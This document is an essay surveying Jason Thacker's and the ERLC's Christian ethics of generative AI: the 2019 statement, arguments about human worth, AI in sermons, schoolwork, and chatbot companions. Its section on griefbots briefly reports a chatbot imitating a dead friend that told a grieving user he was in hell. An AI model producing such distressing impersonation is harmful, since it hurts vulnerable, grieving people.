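# Jason Thacker on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

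## Thacker's ethics of AI before ChatGPT and his first response to it

Jason Thacker is a Southern Baptist ethicist who writes mainly about technology. He teaches philosophy and ethics at Boyce College in Louisville, Kentucky, and directs the research institute of the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), where he has worked since 2014. His faculty page, Boyce College's *Jason Thacker*, lists a first degree in communication studies from the University of Tennessee, then a Master of Divinity and a doctorate from the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary. He joined the Boyce faculty in June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then he had been working on AI for more than four years.

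The ERLC handles ethics and public policy for the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with about 12.3 million members in 2025. Southern Baptist churches govern themselves. They pool money for missions and send voting "messengers" to an annual meeting, but no national office can order a congregation to use or avoid a piece of software, so what Thacker and the ERLC publish on AI is advice.

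Thacker wrote his first book, *The Age of AI* (2020), for church members with no technical background. Its chapters cover the self, medicine, family, work, war, data and the future. According to John Dyer's review, DTS Voice's *The Age of AI*, each chapter sets possible goods beside possible harms. For example, software may spot what a seasoned doctor misses in a scan, but it may also encourage doctors to treat a patient as data. The book is a product of its date. Looking back in 2026 in IACE's *The Age of AI*, Raymond Stewart noted that Thacker's stock examples were Siri and Alexa and that he gave much space to remote prospects such as sex robots and the merging of people with machines. Stewart also found some of the reasoning too quick. Thacker defended building AI weapons as a deterrent, arguing that others will build them anyway, and Stewart replied that nobody would accept this argument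 for biological weapons.

Thacker then published *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* (2022), which deals with misinformation, polarisation and conduct online. AI and Faith's *A Review of Following Jesus in a Digital Age by Jason Thacker* recommends the book but criticises Thacker for claiming scientific support without citing any scientific literature. He also edited *The Digital Public Square* (2023), a more academic collection on subjects such as content moderation, hate speech and digital authoritarianism. He wrote two of its thirteen chapters, one on the philosophy of technology and one on truth and conspiracy theories.

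### The 2019 Statement

The ERLC released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" in Washington on April 11, 2019. Thacker led the project and the drafting, working with specialists in business, public policy, technology, ethics and theology, so the wording is not his alone. The statement had about 65 first signers according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), and nearly 70 according to Strode's *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (2019). The signers included J. D. Greear, then president of the SBC, the ERLC's president Russell Moore, the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, and Tripp Parker, a manager at Amazon.

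Each of the document's twelve articles pairs an affirmation with a denial, so the signers commit to a doctrine and reject a particular misreading of it. Several cover single fields, including medicine, sexuality, work, privacy and war. Most of the general ethics is in four of the articles.

Article 1 concerns the image of God, the doctrine drawn from Genesis 1:26-27 that God made human beings in his likeness. The signers affirm that this gives every person "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency". They deny that technology should "be assigned a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency", or that anyone should use it to usurp the dominion over creation that God entrusted to people.

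In Article 2, which treats AI as a technology, the signers call its development "a demonstration of the unique creative abilities of human beings" and hope it will relieve suffering, but they deny that the use of AI is morally neutral. At the time, Thacker himself called technology both "amoral" and "not morally neutral" in *What Does the Bible Say about Technology?*, an excerpt from *The Age of AI*. The two claims are compatible because the first is about guilt and the second is about influence. A sword cannot sin, and Scripture, he says, never condemns a tool for being evil, but a technology still "influences and changes us each time we use it".

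Article 3 allows people to use AI "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making", but not to "cede our moral accountability or responsibilities to any form of AI". The drafters give the theological reason that God will judge human beings, not their tools, for what they and their tools do. It follows that a doctor or an officer who acts on a machine's recommendation remains answerable for the result, however good the machine is.

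Article 12, on the future, applies the first article to machines that do not yet exist. The signers affirm that "God alone has the power to create life". They deny that AI will make people "more or less human", ever equal them in worth, or satisfy the longing for a perfect world.

Friendly readers had reservations. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the document was strong in theology and theory but weaker on practical problems. Parker, who had reviewed the text before publication, thought it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who build AI and wanted a more positive account of what AI could do for society. Others found it too narrow theologically. Thacker answered some of these criticisms in the ERLC's *Nine months later*. He explained that the drafters had kept the document short and general because they wanted categories that would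 last, and that the narrowness "was by design" because they did not claim to speak for all evangelicals, let alone all Christians. That is a fair answer to the charge of narrowness but a weaker one to Brenner's complaint, because a pastor or an engineer with a decision to make still has to work out how the categories apply.

### The image-of-God argument

The 2019 Statement contains the conclusion of an argument about human worth but not much of the argument. Thacker had a version of it in *The Age of AI*, where, as Carlos Arias reports in AI and Faith's *Review*, he held that people have a value in God's eyes independent of their current value to the world. The fullest version came later, from Thacker (2024), in *Defining Humanity Down*, an article for a Christian legal journal. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

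1. If human worth rests on some ability, then a machine with that ability has a claim to the same worth, and a human being without it has a weaker claim or none.
2. Machines now perform, or convincingly imitate, many of the abilities that people have treated as distinctively human.
3. Some human beings lack those abilities.
4. Every human being nonetheless has full and equal worth.
5. So human worth does not rest on an ability.
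6. It rests on a status that God has given to human beings as such.
7. So no machine, however capable, can take that worth away or earn it.

Thacker devotes much of the article to arguing that Christians themselves have often accepted the mistaken starting point. He describes three traditional readings of the image of God. The "substantive" reading locates it in reason, creativity or language, the "relational" reading in the capacity for relationships with God and other people, and the "representative" reading in the work of governing creation on God's behalf. He thinks each identifies something true about most people, but all three have difficulty accounting for those who cannot reason, relate or govern in the expected way, such as people with cognitive disabilities, young children and the unborn.

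Philosophers have tried to repair the first view. John Rawls proposed treating the relevant capacity as a "range property", which everybody above a threshold possesses equally even if some have far more of the underlying ability than others. Thacker mentions this without pursuing it. The idea handles differences of degree well, but it is less help with human beings who will never reach the threshold, who are Thacker's concern. Another option is to count potential. Thacker argues against this by quoting the German Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann, who held that there are no potential persons, because "nothing develops into a person". Spaemann's only test of personhood was biological membership of the human race. Thacker accepts this and calls the image of God an "ontological status", meaning that it belongs to what a human being is and does not vary with performance.

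The existence of people who lack the prized abilities, together with the conviction that they matter as much as anyone, is enough to refute the ability view, so the argument depends very little on AI. AI is the occasion for making it. When only humans could write an essay or hold a conversation, a person could believe that worth rested on such abilities and seldom notice the consequences. Thacker also doubts that machines will ever reach human-level general intelligence, but the argument does not require him to be right about that, because human worth would be the same even if a machine outdid everyone at everything.

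The last step, however, contains two claims. It follows readily enough that no machine can take away a status given by God. But the failure of the ability view does not show that no machine could have a high moral worth of its own. That claim also needs the premise that God gave this status to humans alone, which Thacker bases on his reading of Genesis.

From this he draws a practical warning that people humanise their machines while dehumanising themselves, which he calls an irony. Writing for the National Association of Evangelicals, he objected to OpenAI's use of the word "reason" for a feature it released in September 2024. His concern was that people come to speak of their own minds as software and their faults as glitches, and then value one another accordingly.

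The obvious objection is that the argument can persuade only those who already believe that God made human beings in his image. Thacker considers a related objection, that appealing to a "status" is unsatisfying when one could point to an actual attribute. He answers with C. S. Lewis's remark that one cannot go on "seeing through" things forever. Explanations do have to stop somewhere, but a defender of the ability view could stop at the ability to reason, so Lewis's point does not favour either side.

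Thacker's better reply is about who may take part in public debate. When legislators regulate, he told Baptist Press in 2023, "someone's morality or understanding of how we are to live" goes into the policy. Any AI law answers the question of what people are worth, and the debate will go on "with or without us". This is close to what theologians call principled pluralism. The blogger at Bob on Books, in *The Digital Public Square* (2023), traces the idea to Richard John Neuhaus, who argued in the 1980s that a public square cannot be stripped of belief and should give Christian convictions a place among others. Thacker urges Christians to adopt principled pluralism in his own chapter of that collection.

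This establishes a right to make the argument in public, but it does not give an unbeliever a reason to accept it. Still, part of the argument does not depend on the theology. Many people with no religion believe that a severely disabled child has the same worth as a professor, which gives them grounds to reject the ability view, though they will need another account of where that worth comes from.

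### First responses to ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. After its release on November 30, 2022, Christian media asked Thacker for comment, and he did not treat it as an emergency. In *ChatGPT and Christian Ethics*, an interview with Dale Chamberlain for ChurchLeaders, he said it could be useful for summarising complex ideas, drafting bits of copy and helping with complicated tasks. He spoke well of professors who were bringing it into their classrooms, but warned about its reliability. He also wanted to look beyond benefits and pitfalls, because he thought a technology changes how its users understand God, themselves and their neighbours. When Chamberlain asked how a machine that appears human affects the idea of the image of God, Thacker gave the argument from status, in sentences he reused almost word for word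 in the 2024 article.

Thacker defended this middle position at greater length in March 2023, on a podcast that has since reissued the conversation as Mere Fidelity's *Replay*. One host, Matthew Lee Anderson, asked why Christians should not "go full hobbit" and reject AI altogether. Anderson suggested that if ChatGPT can replace much office writing, it is because industrial society had already made that writing mechanical, and that AI merely completes a dehumanising system. Thacker agreed with much of this. He said that a lot of published prose, including some of his own, is formulaic, and that schools had long rewarded students for transferring information. But he did not think Christians should therefore reject AI. He argued that God gave people the ability to make things, from the hoe onwards, and that those who reject machines usually reject only the newest ones.

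This answer rests on a view of technology that Thacker places between instrumentalism and determinism. Instrumentalists regard a technology as a tool that is good or bad depending on how it is used. Determinists, among whom Thacker counts the French Protestant sociologist Jacques Ellul, see a drive towards efficiency that human beings can no longer stop. Thacker agrees with Ellul that technology is not neutral, because it carries values, above all efficiency and convenience, and shapes its users whatever they intend. He also keeps the instrumentalists' emphasis on human responsibility. He therefore asked Christians to slow down and think about what AI is doing to them before settling on "full embrace" or "full rejection".

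Thacker's position between instrumentalism and determinism may not be stable. Smith (2023), reviewing *The Digital Public Square*, pointed out that he lacks a rigorous account of agency and doesn't make clear when people who act through digital systems are accountable. The podcast supports this criticism. Alastair Roberts, the other host, argued that nobody decided to build a society around the car, and that competition drives the adoption of AI in the same way, because each country or company fears falling behind. Thacker said he wished he had a simple answer to how anyone could stop this, and called the problem "quite daunting".

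Thacker called for an "all hands-on-deck approach", with parts for government, industry, churches and individuals. He was sceptical of industry's part. He said that companies publish much the same six or seven ethical principles but rarely put them into operation, and that ethics staff are "the first to go" in layoffs. He also didn't expect much from Washington soon, because left and right agreed that technology was a problem but on little else.

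He took the same position on regulation after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The possibility of a national or global agency to oversee AI came up at the hearing. "We do need the government involved", Thacker told Baptist Press, but AI was not something that "simple government regulation" would take care of. He said churches and individuals had to learn to use these systems well, which required a firm understanding of what a human being is. In June 2023, the SBC's messengers adopted their own resolution on AI.

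The claim that regulation is necessary but insufficient is easy to accept, since no law can teach a person to use a chatbot wisely. Thacker's starting point is harder to defend. On the podcast he said that change would start "at the individual level" and work its way up, but individuals acting alone cannot relieve the pressure Roberts had described. A company that holds back loses ground to its rivals, and the technology spreads anyway.

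## Sermons and pastoral work

Clergy began asking ChatGPT for sermons within weeks of its release, so Thacker's advice to slow down before accepting or rejecting AI soon applied to sermon writing. Crary (2023), in *ChatGPT is coming for religion*, reported for the Associated Press that Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in New York State, read out a sermon and asked his congregation to guess who had written it. When he told them it was ChatGPT, several people clapped.

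Thacker told the AP that "wise, virtuous pastors" would keep immersing themselves in their own sermons. He was more worried about other pastors. Many pastors are "overworked, exhausted, filled with anxiety", he said, and he could see why those who couldn't do everything expected of them might "start passing ideas off as their own". He also feared that young pastors would come to rely on generative AI without noticing its faults.

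Thacker also raised a concern beyond honesty. He told Baptist Press that "Gospel transformation is not about information transfer" and that ChatGPT might present the gospel but could not preach it. He explained to the Illinois Baptist that a sermon is meant to change the whole person, which can happen only after the preacher has wrestled with God's Word and been "shaped by it himself".

A pastor can satisfy one of these concerns and not the other. Franklin was honest with his congregation in the end, but he had not wrestled with anything. A pastor who studied a passage all week and then had a chatbot turn his notes into a sermon would have done much of the wrestling, but he would mislead his church if he didn't tell them he had used the chatbot.

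### The 2025 guide

In September 2025, the ERLC gave pastors fuller advice in *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide with six principles and twelve scenarios, each posing a question that a church leader might have to answer. The cover credits the "ERLC Research Team", and RaShan Frost, the commission's director of research, signed the foreword. Thacker's known role is smaller. The Christian Post's *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons* quotes him, as a senior fellow, saying the guide should "equip pastors and ministry leaders", and he discussed AI on an ERLC podcast around the same time. The guide also lists his book *The Age of AI* as further reading. Some of the guide's language is very close to his, including the contrast between transferring information and transforming a person. He may well have drafted parts of it, but Frost uses the same contrast, so the similarity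 doesn't show who wrote which parts.

In the first scenario, a group of church planters (pastors starting new congregations) discuss AI. Most also have other jobs and can't spend as many hours on a sermon as a salaried pastor does. One uses AI to outline the passage, gather resources and explain hard verses simply. Another knows a pastor who preaches AI-drafted sermons after light editing, and sees no problem because the pastor still does the preaching. A third is uneasy but wants to know whether there is an ethical way to use the tools.

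After expressing sympathy, the research team argues that preaching is an act of worship and that God uses the study behind it to change the preacher. If he skips that study, he loses the change, and his congregation suffers from teaching that didn't come out of his own engagement with Scripture. The team therefore calls letting AI replace this work, broadly speaking, "unwise and unethical". The team adds that AI systems make mistakes and may favour interpretations that Baptists reject.

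Thacker argues that pastors best use AI "once one has done the hard work of exegesis and research" (exegesis is the close interpretation of a biblical text). They may then use it as one tool among many, provided it serves to "only augment our work, never to replace or substitute for it".

This clearly condemns the lightly edited AI sermon, but it is less helpful with the planters' actual problem, lack of time. A planter who may use AI only after finishing his research has already spent most of the time he needed to save. The team tells him to put teaching ahead of other important parts of ministry, but he still has to do those too.

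In the fifth scenario, another overstretched church planter asks about using an AI assistant for administration. The ERLC team is more receptive here and thinks this can be "a great use of these tools", since much office work needs no personal touch. But it asks whether people might think they are dealing with the pastor when they are dealing with software, and whether the assistant would take over a job that a volunteer used to do or that a young member might learn from.

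The team also supports using AI for translation in the sixth scenario. A church with many new migrants may use it to translate speech and writing, with a native speaker checking the results where possible, especially written documents. The team treats this as a stopgap until the church can raise up a leader who speaks both languages. The team is less favourable towards AI artwork in the seventh scenario. It says generated images are "not always wrong", but a church should prefer human artists and ideally pay them, partly because using a machine may suggest that their work has little value. A church that does use AI for artwork should say so and bear in mind that many artists never agreed to have their work used in training.

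The team comes close to a refusal in the ninth scenario, in which a church has software that fills gaps in visitors' contact cards with information from outside sources. The staff like this, but some visitors are understandably nervous. The team advises against the feature because the visitors have not consented, nobody knows how the companies will use the data, and information is hard to remove from a system that has been trained on it. It recommends that the church get to know people in person instead.

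The augment-or-replace test explains only some of these answers. The database fails because of privacy, and would fail even if it replaced nobody's work. Translation software does stand in for a human interpreter, yet the team allows it where the church has none. A tired church planter could ask why he may not have a stopgap too. The best reply is the argument about formation, which explains more than the test does. Listeners need to understand the words, whoever translates them, but preparing a sermon is supposed to change the preacher.

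### What pastors do and what churchgoers think

Lifeway Research, the polling arm of the SBC's publishing house, Lifeway Christian Resources, surveyed both groups in the same month. For *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors and asked what best described "your own current use of AI or Artificial Intelligence for ministry". Ten percent used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it. Another 18% were waiting for better examples, 18% were intentionally avoiding AI and 20% were ignoring it. Baptists were among the more reluctant, with 6% using it regularly and 29% experimenting.

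The pastors could also select from six concerns. The most common was that AI content contains errors and needs editing (84%), while 62% were concerned that users do not disclose AI's part in their work. The least common, at 55%, was that "God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person", although 66% of Baptists chose it. This concern is the closest to Thacker's. It is also more durable than the concern about errors, because better software could reduce errors without making AI a person.

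Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,200 Americans who attend services at least monthly. Sixty-one percent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity". Forty-four percent agreed with a statement that begins "I see nothing wrong with my pastor using Artificial Intelligence" and refers to help with preparing sermons, while 43% disagreed and 13% were unsure. "Help" could mean checking a date or writing the whole text, so the answers don't show how much AI use churchgoers would accept.

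Barna, another Christian research firm, reported much wider use in 2026. Only 13% of pastors said they did not use AI at all, and 24% said they used it to write or edit sermons. Growth may explain some of the difference, and so may the survey questions, because a pastor who has asked a chatbot for ideas a few times might not say he uses AI "for ministry". The Washington Times (2026) reported that use in sermon writing had risen from 12% in 2024, but that 12% was the share of pastors who felt comfortable with the practice, so the figures don't show that use has doubled.

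### The Brentwood Statement

Lifeway also convened the meeting that led to the next set of advice, bringing pastors, professors and representatives of SBC entities to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, on April 10, 2026 (Waggoner, 2026, *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings*). Thacker, the primary drafter of the advice, said the aim was to help churches "critically engage these tools, not uncritically embrace nor reject them".

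The result, Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), came out on June 8, shortly before the SBC's annual meeting. It names Thacker as "Principal Drafter" and thanks the heads of SBC bodies, including the ERLC's president and six seminary presidents, for "cooperation and support". They are not listed as signatories. The text has seven principles:

1. Pursue wisdom. Technology is not neutral, and ministers should ask whether they ought to use a tool as well as whether they can.
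2. Champion God-given dignity. People's worth comes from God and not from what they contribute, and ministers must not outsource the formative parts of their work.
3. Promote truth and fidelity. Ministers should teach people to recognise falsehood, and should care for them in person.
4. Cultivate trust and integrity. Ministers should be open about AI, check what it produces and reject plagiarism.
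5. Protect privacy. Churches hold sensitive information in trust and should be very cautious about giving it to AI systems.
6. Represent and proclaim the kingdom of God. AI may help to carry the gospel message but cannot take the place of an evangelist.
7. Model faithful leadership. Ministers should teach their churches to think critically about AI.

The most demanding rule is that ministers should be open about "any use of AI" in their work and discuss it with other leaders, staff, volunteers and the whole congregation. Taken literally, this would include using a spelling checker. Scott McConnell, who directs Lifeway Research, pointed out in The Baptist Paper's *Pastors, churchgoers hold mixed view of AI and its use* (2026) that some pastors may be using AI without knowing it, because so many everyday tools contain it. A sensible reading would limit the rule to uses that members would want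 to know about. Even then, if churchgoers are as divided as the survey suggests, a pastor who discloses AI help with his sermons will often have to defend it.

On plagiarism, the Lifeway text says that whatever ministers say, write or post under their own names "ultimately must be of our own work", though AI may sometimes augment it. Ministers abdicate their responsibility if they pass off the work of "someone or something" as their own, but also if they rely too heavily on AI or outsource their work to it. Disclosing that a sermon was fully generated would therefore not be enough to make it acceptable.

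The privacy rule covers both what goes into a system and what comes out. Companies may train models on personal data in ways that church members never knowingly agreed to. Consent is required but not enough. AI may also reveal things about congregations that it is unwise for their leaders to know, a concern similar to the one about the visitor database. Pastors should also be careful about uploading their own sermons, since others may gain access to them.

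The drafters accept that God can use AI to carry the message in evangelism. They deny that a machine can be a "minister of reconciliation", because Christians are supposed to tell others what God has done for them and a machine cannot experience salvation. This reasoning would allow a tract translated by AI but not a chatbot presented as a missionary.

### Stricter and looser views

Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University in Texas, holds much the same beliefs about preaching but reaches a stricter conclusion. In Christianity Today's *AI Has No Place in the Pulpit* (2023), he distinguished technologies that extend a pastor's work from those that substitute for it. A telephone call can extend pastoral care, though a pastor who only telephoned would be neglecting his duty. Pastors could use ChatGPT to interpret the passage and write the sermon, leaving them free for the real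 work of ministry, but East considers those tasks the real work. He later said in a public radio story carried by WYSU (2025) that "the drudgery is part of the point".

East also answers the common objection that a chatbot is no different from a biblical commentary. He writes that commentaries are "guides, not ghostwriters", and that each gives the perspective of a particular person who has spent a long time with the text. The first point is convincing against generated sermons, but less convincing against a pastor who asks a chatbot only for background and checks the answer, since that pastor is using it as a guide.

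East's remarks on writing are a more serious challenge to the ERLC's rule. He holds that writers discover what they think as they write, through false starts and wrong turns. If so, a preacher who studies first and then has AI write the draft still misses part of what was supposed to form him. The ERLC team itself describes the whole "process of sermon development" as a way that God refines the preacher's heart. By that reasoning, allowing AI after exegesis and research may still be too early.

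Russell Moore, the former head of the ERLC, sets a different limit. In *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach*, Moore (2023) accepts that a chatbot can research, write and perhaps even orate, but argues that it cannot preach, because preaching is a personal delivery of news from God. He compares the congregation to parents waiting for an officer to tell them what has happened to their missing son. The parents care about the wording, but the news ought to come from a human being, in person.

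This rules out a machine preaching. It applies less clearly to a person preaching a sermon that a machine wrote, although Moore does expect the preacher to have "grappled with the text" himself. But when Moore preached his first sermon at twelve, his pastor gave him a book of "sermon starters" with ready-made outlines and applications, and he still thinks something valuable happened when he preached. This suggests that borrowed structure need not spoil a sermon, at least for a beginner with a pastor to teach him.

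Nathan Leamer, a technology policy consultant, puts more weight on what churches could gain. In WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI*, he describes a church in northern Virginia that uses AI to translate its weekly services into nearly 20 languages. He argues that AI can save small churches hours of work, which they can spend visiting the sick and counselling people. Thacker and the ERLC team would have little objection to that. But Leamer also wants a "TheologianGPT" approved by a trusted Christian institution. Such a system might address the ERLC's concern about hidden bias against Baptist beliefs, but it would not address the concern about formation, and might make that problem worse because pastors would have less reason to check its answers.

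Others make a theological case for AI in the sermon itself. Yi-Li Lin, a Presbyterian pastor in Taiwan, notes that many people, living and dead, already influence preaching, as does the Holy Spirit, and sees room for AI among these influences. In Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025), a minister named Carriker, who uses AI to start drafts or supply conclusions, asks why the Holy Spirit could not work through it. Proclaim & Defend's *Can AI Preach My Sermon?* gives the good reply that God can work through anything, but pastors still have to judge what they should do. Carriker's question defeats the claim that God *could not* use an AI-assisted sermon, but the ERLC's argument depends only on the more modest claim that the preacher loses something by not doing the work.

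### An outline that the pastor rewrites

People who agree that AI should assist and not replace the preacher still disagree about how he may use it. Mirante (2026), in *Do You Need a Soul to Preach?*, uses nearly the same formula and allows help with a sermon's ideas and structure. 9Marks' *The Pastor’s Public Ministry and Generative AI* strongly discourages pastors from asking AI for an outline, at least until they have wrestled with the passage themselves. The formula is compatible with both positions because it doesn't specify what AI must not replace. An AI outline that the pastor rewrites counts as assistance if the formula applies to the sermon as a whole, but as replacement if it applies to each important step in making the sermon.

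The ERLC's rule that study should come before AI helps here. A pastor who asks AI for an outline before studying the passage will probably read it with the outline's divisions and emphases in mind, even if he later changes every sentence. If he studies first, makes his own outline and then asks AI what he has missed, he has done the work the rule is meant to protect. A pastor who studies carefully, gives AI his notes and rewrites the outline it returns is a harder case. He satisfies the rule as written, but East would say that arranging the material was part of finding out what he had to say. Neither the guide nor the Brentwood Statement settles this. The research team never gives a direct verdict even on the planter who uses AI to outline his passages, though he seems to be using AI too soon under the rule, since outlining a passage is normally part of studying it.

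Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid some harmless uses. Griffin Gulledge, a Baptist pastor in Georgia, told the Illinois Baptist that he had trouble establishing how the twelve apostles died, so he asked ChatGPT and then checked the answer in his own books. He used AI in the middle of his research, but it is hard to see what it replaced. Another pastor, Josh Howerton, uses AI in a way that is less clearly harmless. Pidcock (2026), in *Josh Howerton's Use of A.I. & His Lack of Credibility*, quotes him as saying that he asks AI every day for things like "20 facts about this passage that most Christians don't know". Howerton says he checks the answers, but Pidcock, a critic, doubts whether he can be trusted to. Even if checking catches the errors, a daily supply of surprising facts could gradually take the place of reading the passage.

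A similar difficulty arises outside the pulpit. 9Marks' *Are AI's Promises of Productivity Worth the Risks for Pastors?* asks whether an email to a church member is administration or pastoral care. A reminder about parking is surely administration and a letter to a widow pastoral care, but much of a pastor's correspondence falls somewhere between. For those messages, the ERLC's question about whether the reader will think the pastor wrote them is probably more useful than asking whether AI has augmented or replaced him.

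## Schoolwork, chatbot companions and faked media

### Schoolwork

Thacker, who teaches undergraduates, added a section on AI to the plagiarism and cheating policy in his syllabus in the first semester after ChatGPT's release. He told WORLD, in *Teachers consider ChatGPT’s place in the classroom*, that passing off the work of "someone or something else" as one's own was deceptive, "full stop". New York City schools had just blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks, but Thacker said "you're not going to ever truly ban it", because students would use it on their phones or at home. He thought teachers could use it for lessons on checking sources, since ChatGPT did not then show where its information came from.

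That January he also told The Baptist Paper that systems like ChatGPT were "deeply concerning" but gave teachers and students a chance to "evaluate with fresh eyes the purpose and design of education" (Roach, 2023, *AI writing software raises concerns and possibilities, Baptist ethicists say*). As he did with preaching, he distinguished between transferring information and transforming people. He thought teachers would have to care less about what students hand in and more about how they think. He made the same point in 2025 in WORLD's *ChatGPA*.

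The diagnosis is persuasive. If a machine can produce the essay, a teacher who looks only at the essay can't tell whether the student learned anything. But in these comments Thacker doesn't explain how a teacher can grade thinking. Brad East, the theologian who opposes AI in sermon writing, does it by having students write essays by hand in class and annotate printed books so that he can see how they read. He allows no laptops, tablets or phones in class except where a student needs one for academic accommodations. His approach qualifies Thacker's point about bans, because even though a school can't control what students do at home, a teacher can have them do some of the work in class.

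The ERLC's research team discusses schoolwork in the second and third scenarios of the 2025 guide. In the second, a seminary student and church intern with too much to read sometimes has AI summarise theological books and commentaries for his courses and his own teaching. The team advises his pastor that AI should "never be relied upon or trusted" for such summaries.

Part of the objection concerns honesty. Many seminaries have an honour code or an AI policy, and a student who has read only a summary cannot truthfully say he has read the book. The team says he should accept a lower grade instead. It also argues that reading is part of a pastor's training and that beginners in particular are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. This second argument is stronger, because a scholar who knows a commentary may notice that a summary has dropped the author's main qualification, while the intern,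 who most wants the summary, probably won't. Amy Flagler, who directs teacher education at Montreat College in North Carolina, gives her students similar advice in WORLD, telling them to be wary of AI while they are still learning to do the job and perhaps to use it afterwards.

The team suggests that the intern take his degree more slowly, or that the church let him count coursework towards his internship. Either would deal with the cause of the problem, though not every student can afford another year. The team also says that using AI is not always wrong, which doesn't fit easily with "never". Perhaps the intern could use a summary to decide which book to read first, or to check his notes after reading. The team doesn't discuss published book reviews, which students can also use instead of reading. Both objections would apply to reviews too, although a named reviewer is answerable for what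 he leaves out.

In the third scenario, a youth pastor overhears teenagers discussing their use of ChatGPT for school assignments. Some have never written a paper without AI. PolitiFact cites a Center for Democracy & Technology report in which 86% of students said they had used AI for school or personal purposes in the previous school year. WORLD reports that in OpenAI's research on college-aged Americans, about 30% of respondents admitted using ChatGPT to draft essays and more than a quarter had used it for exam answers.

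The ERLC team tells the youth pastor to begin by asking what the students are doing, how, and why. Many are overworked, and some think they cannot keep up without AI. He should remind them that their worth does not depend on their grades and encourage them to talk to their teachers, whose rules differ widely. But he must also tell them that passing off the work of someone or something else as their own "is deceptive, constitutes plagiarism, and is sinful".

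The words "or something" matter here, as they did in Thacker's comment two years earlier. The team's reasoning doesn't require a victim of theft, though people often think of plagiarism as a kind of theft. A student who replies that he has stolen nothing, because a chatbot has no claim to its sentences, has still deceived his teacher, who takes the paper as evidence of what he can do. Andrew Walker, an ethicist at Southern Seminary, made the same point when he told Roach that such conduct violates the ninth commandment, which forbids false witness.

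If using AI for schoolwork is wrong because it is deceptive, then disclosing it removes the wrong. A student whose teacher requires AI use, as some do, is not a plagiarist. But he may still learn very little, so the team also needs its account of what education is for. The team argues that "the process of learning is part of the value of education", that students need to make mistakes to learn from them, and that the final purpose of education is to become more like Christ and to love God and neighbour.

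An unbeliever could accept most of this without the last step, the theological purpose. East compares using ChatGPT to having a robot carry you for a mile, which does nothing for your legs. Josh Brake, who teaches engineering at Harvey Mudd College, had ChatGPT complete his first assignment of term in under 30 seconds and told his students how much they would lose by doing the same. The theological purpose adds a reason to care about honesty and patience even where the skill has become useless. That is an advantage over East's comparison as machines take over more skills.

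The youth pastor had also wondered whether students might use AI to edit or correct their own work. The team doesn't quite answer him, saying only that students should find out what each teacher allows. Asking AI for a list of grammatical mistakes and then correcting them oneself would seem consistent with both arguments, though accepting a rewritten paragraph may conflict with both.

### Counselling and companionship

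An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Thacker has commented briefly on a related product, the "griefbot", which imitates a dead person. Christianity Today's *AI Necromancy Impersonates the Dead* tells the story of Christi Angel, a Christian in New York who gave a service called Project December details about a close friend who had died. The resulting chatbot wrote much as he had, and then told her that he was in hell. Thacker called for an "all-hands-on-deck approach" to such products, a phrase he had used about AI in general in 2023. More specifically, he advised churches to discuss griefbots before anyone needs comfort, because people find it much harder to decide well while in pain.

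The ERLC team gives fuller advice on chatbot therapy. In the fourth scenario, a church member wants biblical counselling but faces a long waiting list. She has found a service offering a form of talk therapy through a chatbot, and she asks her pastor whether she may use it. The team would "highly discourage" it. It says the pastor should commend her for seeking help, learn more about her troubles in consultation with the leaders of the women's ministry, and find members who will support her. He should look for further help where she needs it, with the local church at the centre. The team reasons that recommending the chatbot might suggest that the church cannot care for her, or that her problems are not important enough for anyone to try.

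Behind this advice is an argument about imitation, which the team sets out partly here and partly in its fourth principle. It goes roughly as follows:

1. God made human beings for community with him and with one another, and much of that community is bodily and takes time.
2. A chatbot can imitate a person, for example by calling itself "I", but it is not a person.
3. Someone who is suffering or lonely needs other people to be with her, as well as information.
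4. A chatbot can supply only the information.
5. So it cannot take the place of other people, however well it imitates them.

The team adds that there is something "inherently impersonal and hollow" about what a chatbot provides, and that AI is not competent to interpret and apply Scripture. A better system might handle Scripture competently, but if the argument is sound, what it provides would still be impersonal and hollow, because that fault comes from what the system is rather than how well it performs.

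But the argument shows only that a chatbot is not enough. A book is not a person either, and that is no reason for a lonely woman to avoid books. To conclude that she should avoid the chatbot, the ERLC team also has to claim that it is likely to push real people out of her life. There are reasons to think so. Baggot points out in *AI Companions* that these systems are available at any hour and can seem to know a user's history better than her neighbours do. The team describes human community, by contrast, as "often messy, time consuming, inefficient, and difficult". A book doesn't compete with friends in this way because it can't respond to its reader.

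The evidence is mixed on whether AI companions displace human relationships. Christian Standard (2026) cites a national survey by Common Sense Media in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey of Americans and Britons by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. But fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. Teenagers may become attached more easily than adults, so these figures do not show that teenagers' use is harmless.

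Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Noorily reviewed the benefits and harms of chatbot companions in *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). They accept that companions can reduce loneliness, especially for people who are isolated or homebound. They also write that early evidence suggests this relief may make it harder to return to human relationships, which is close to the claim the ERLC team needs. However, they cite an article on a university's news site for this, and they call for research on relationships with chatbots that last years instead of weeks.

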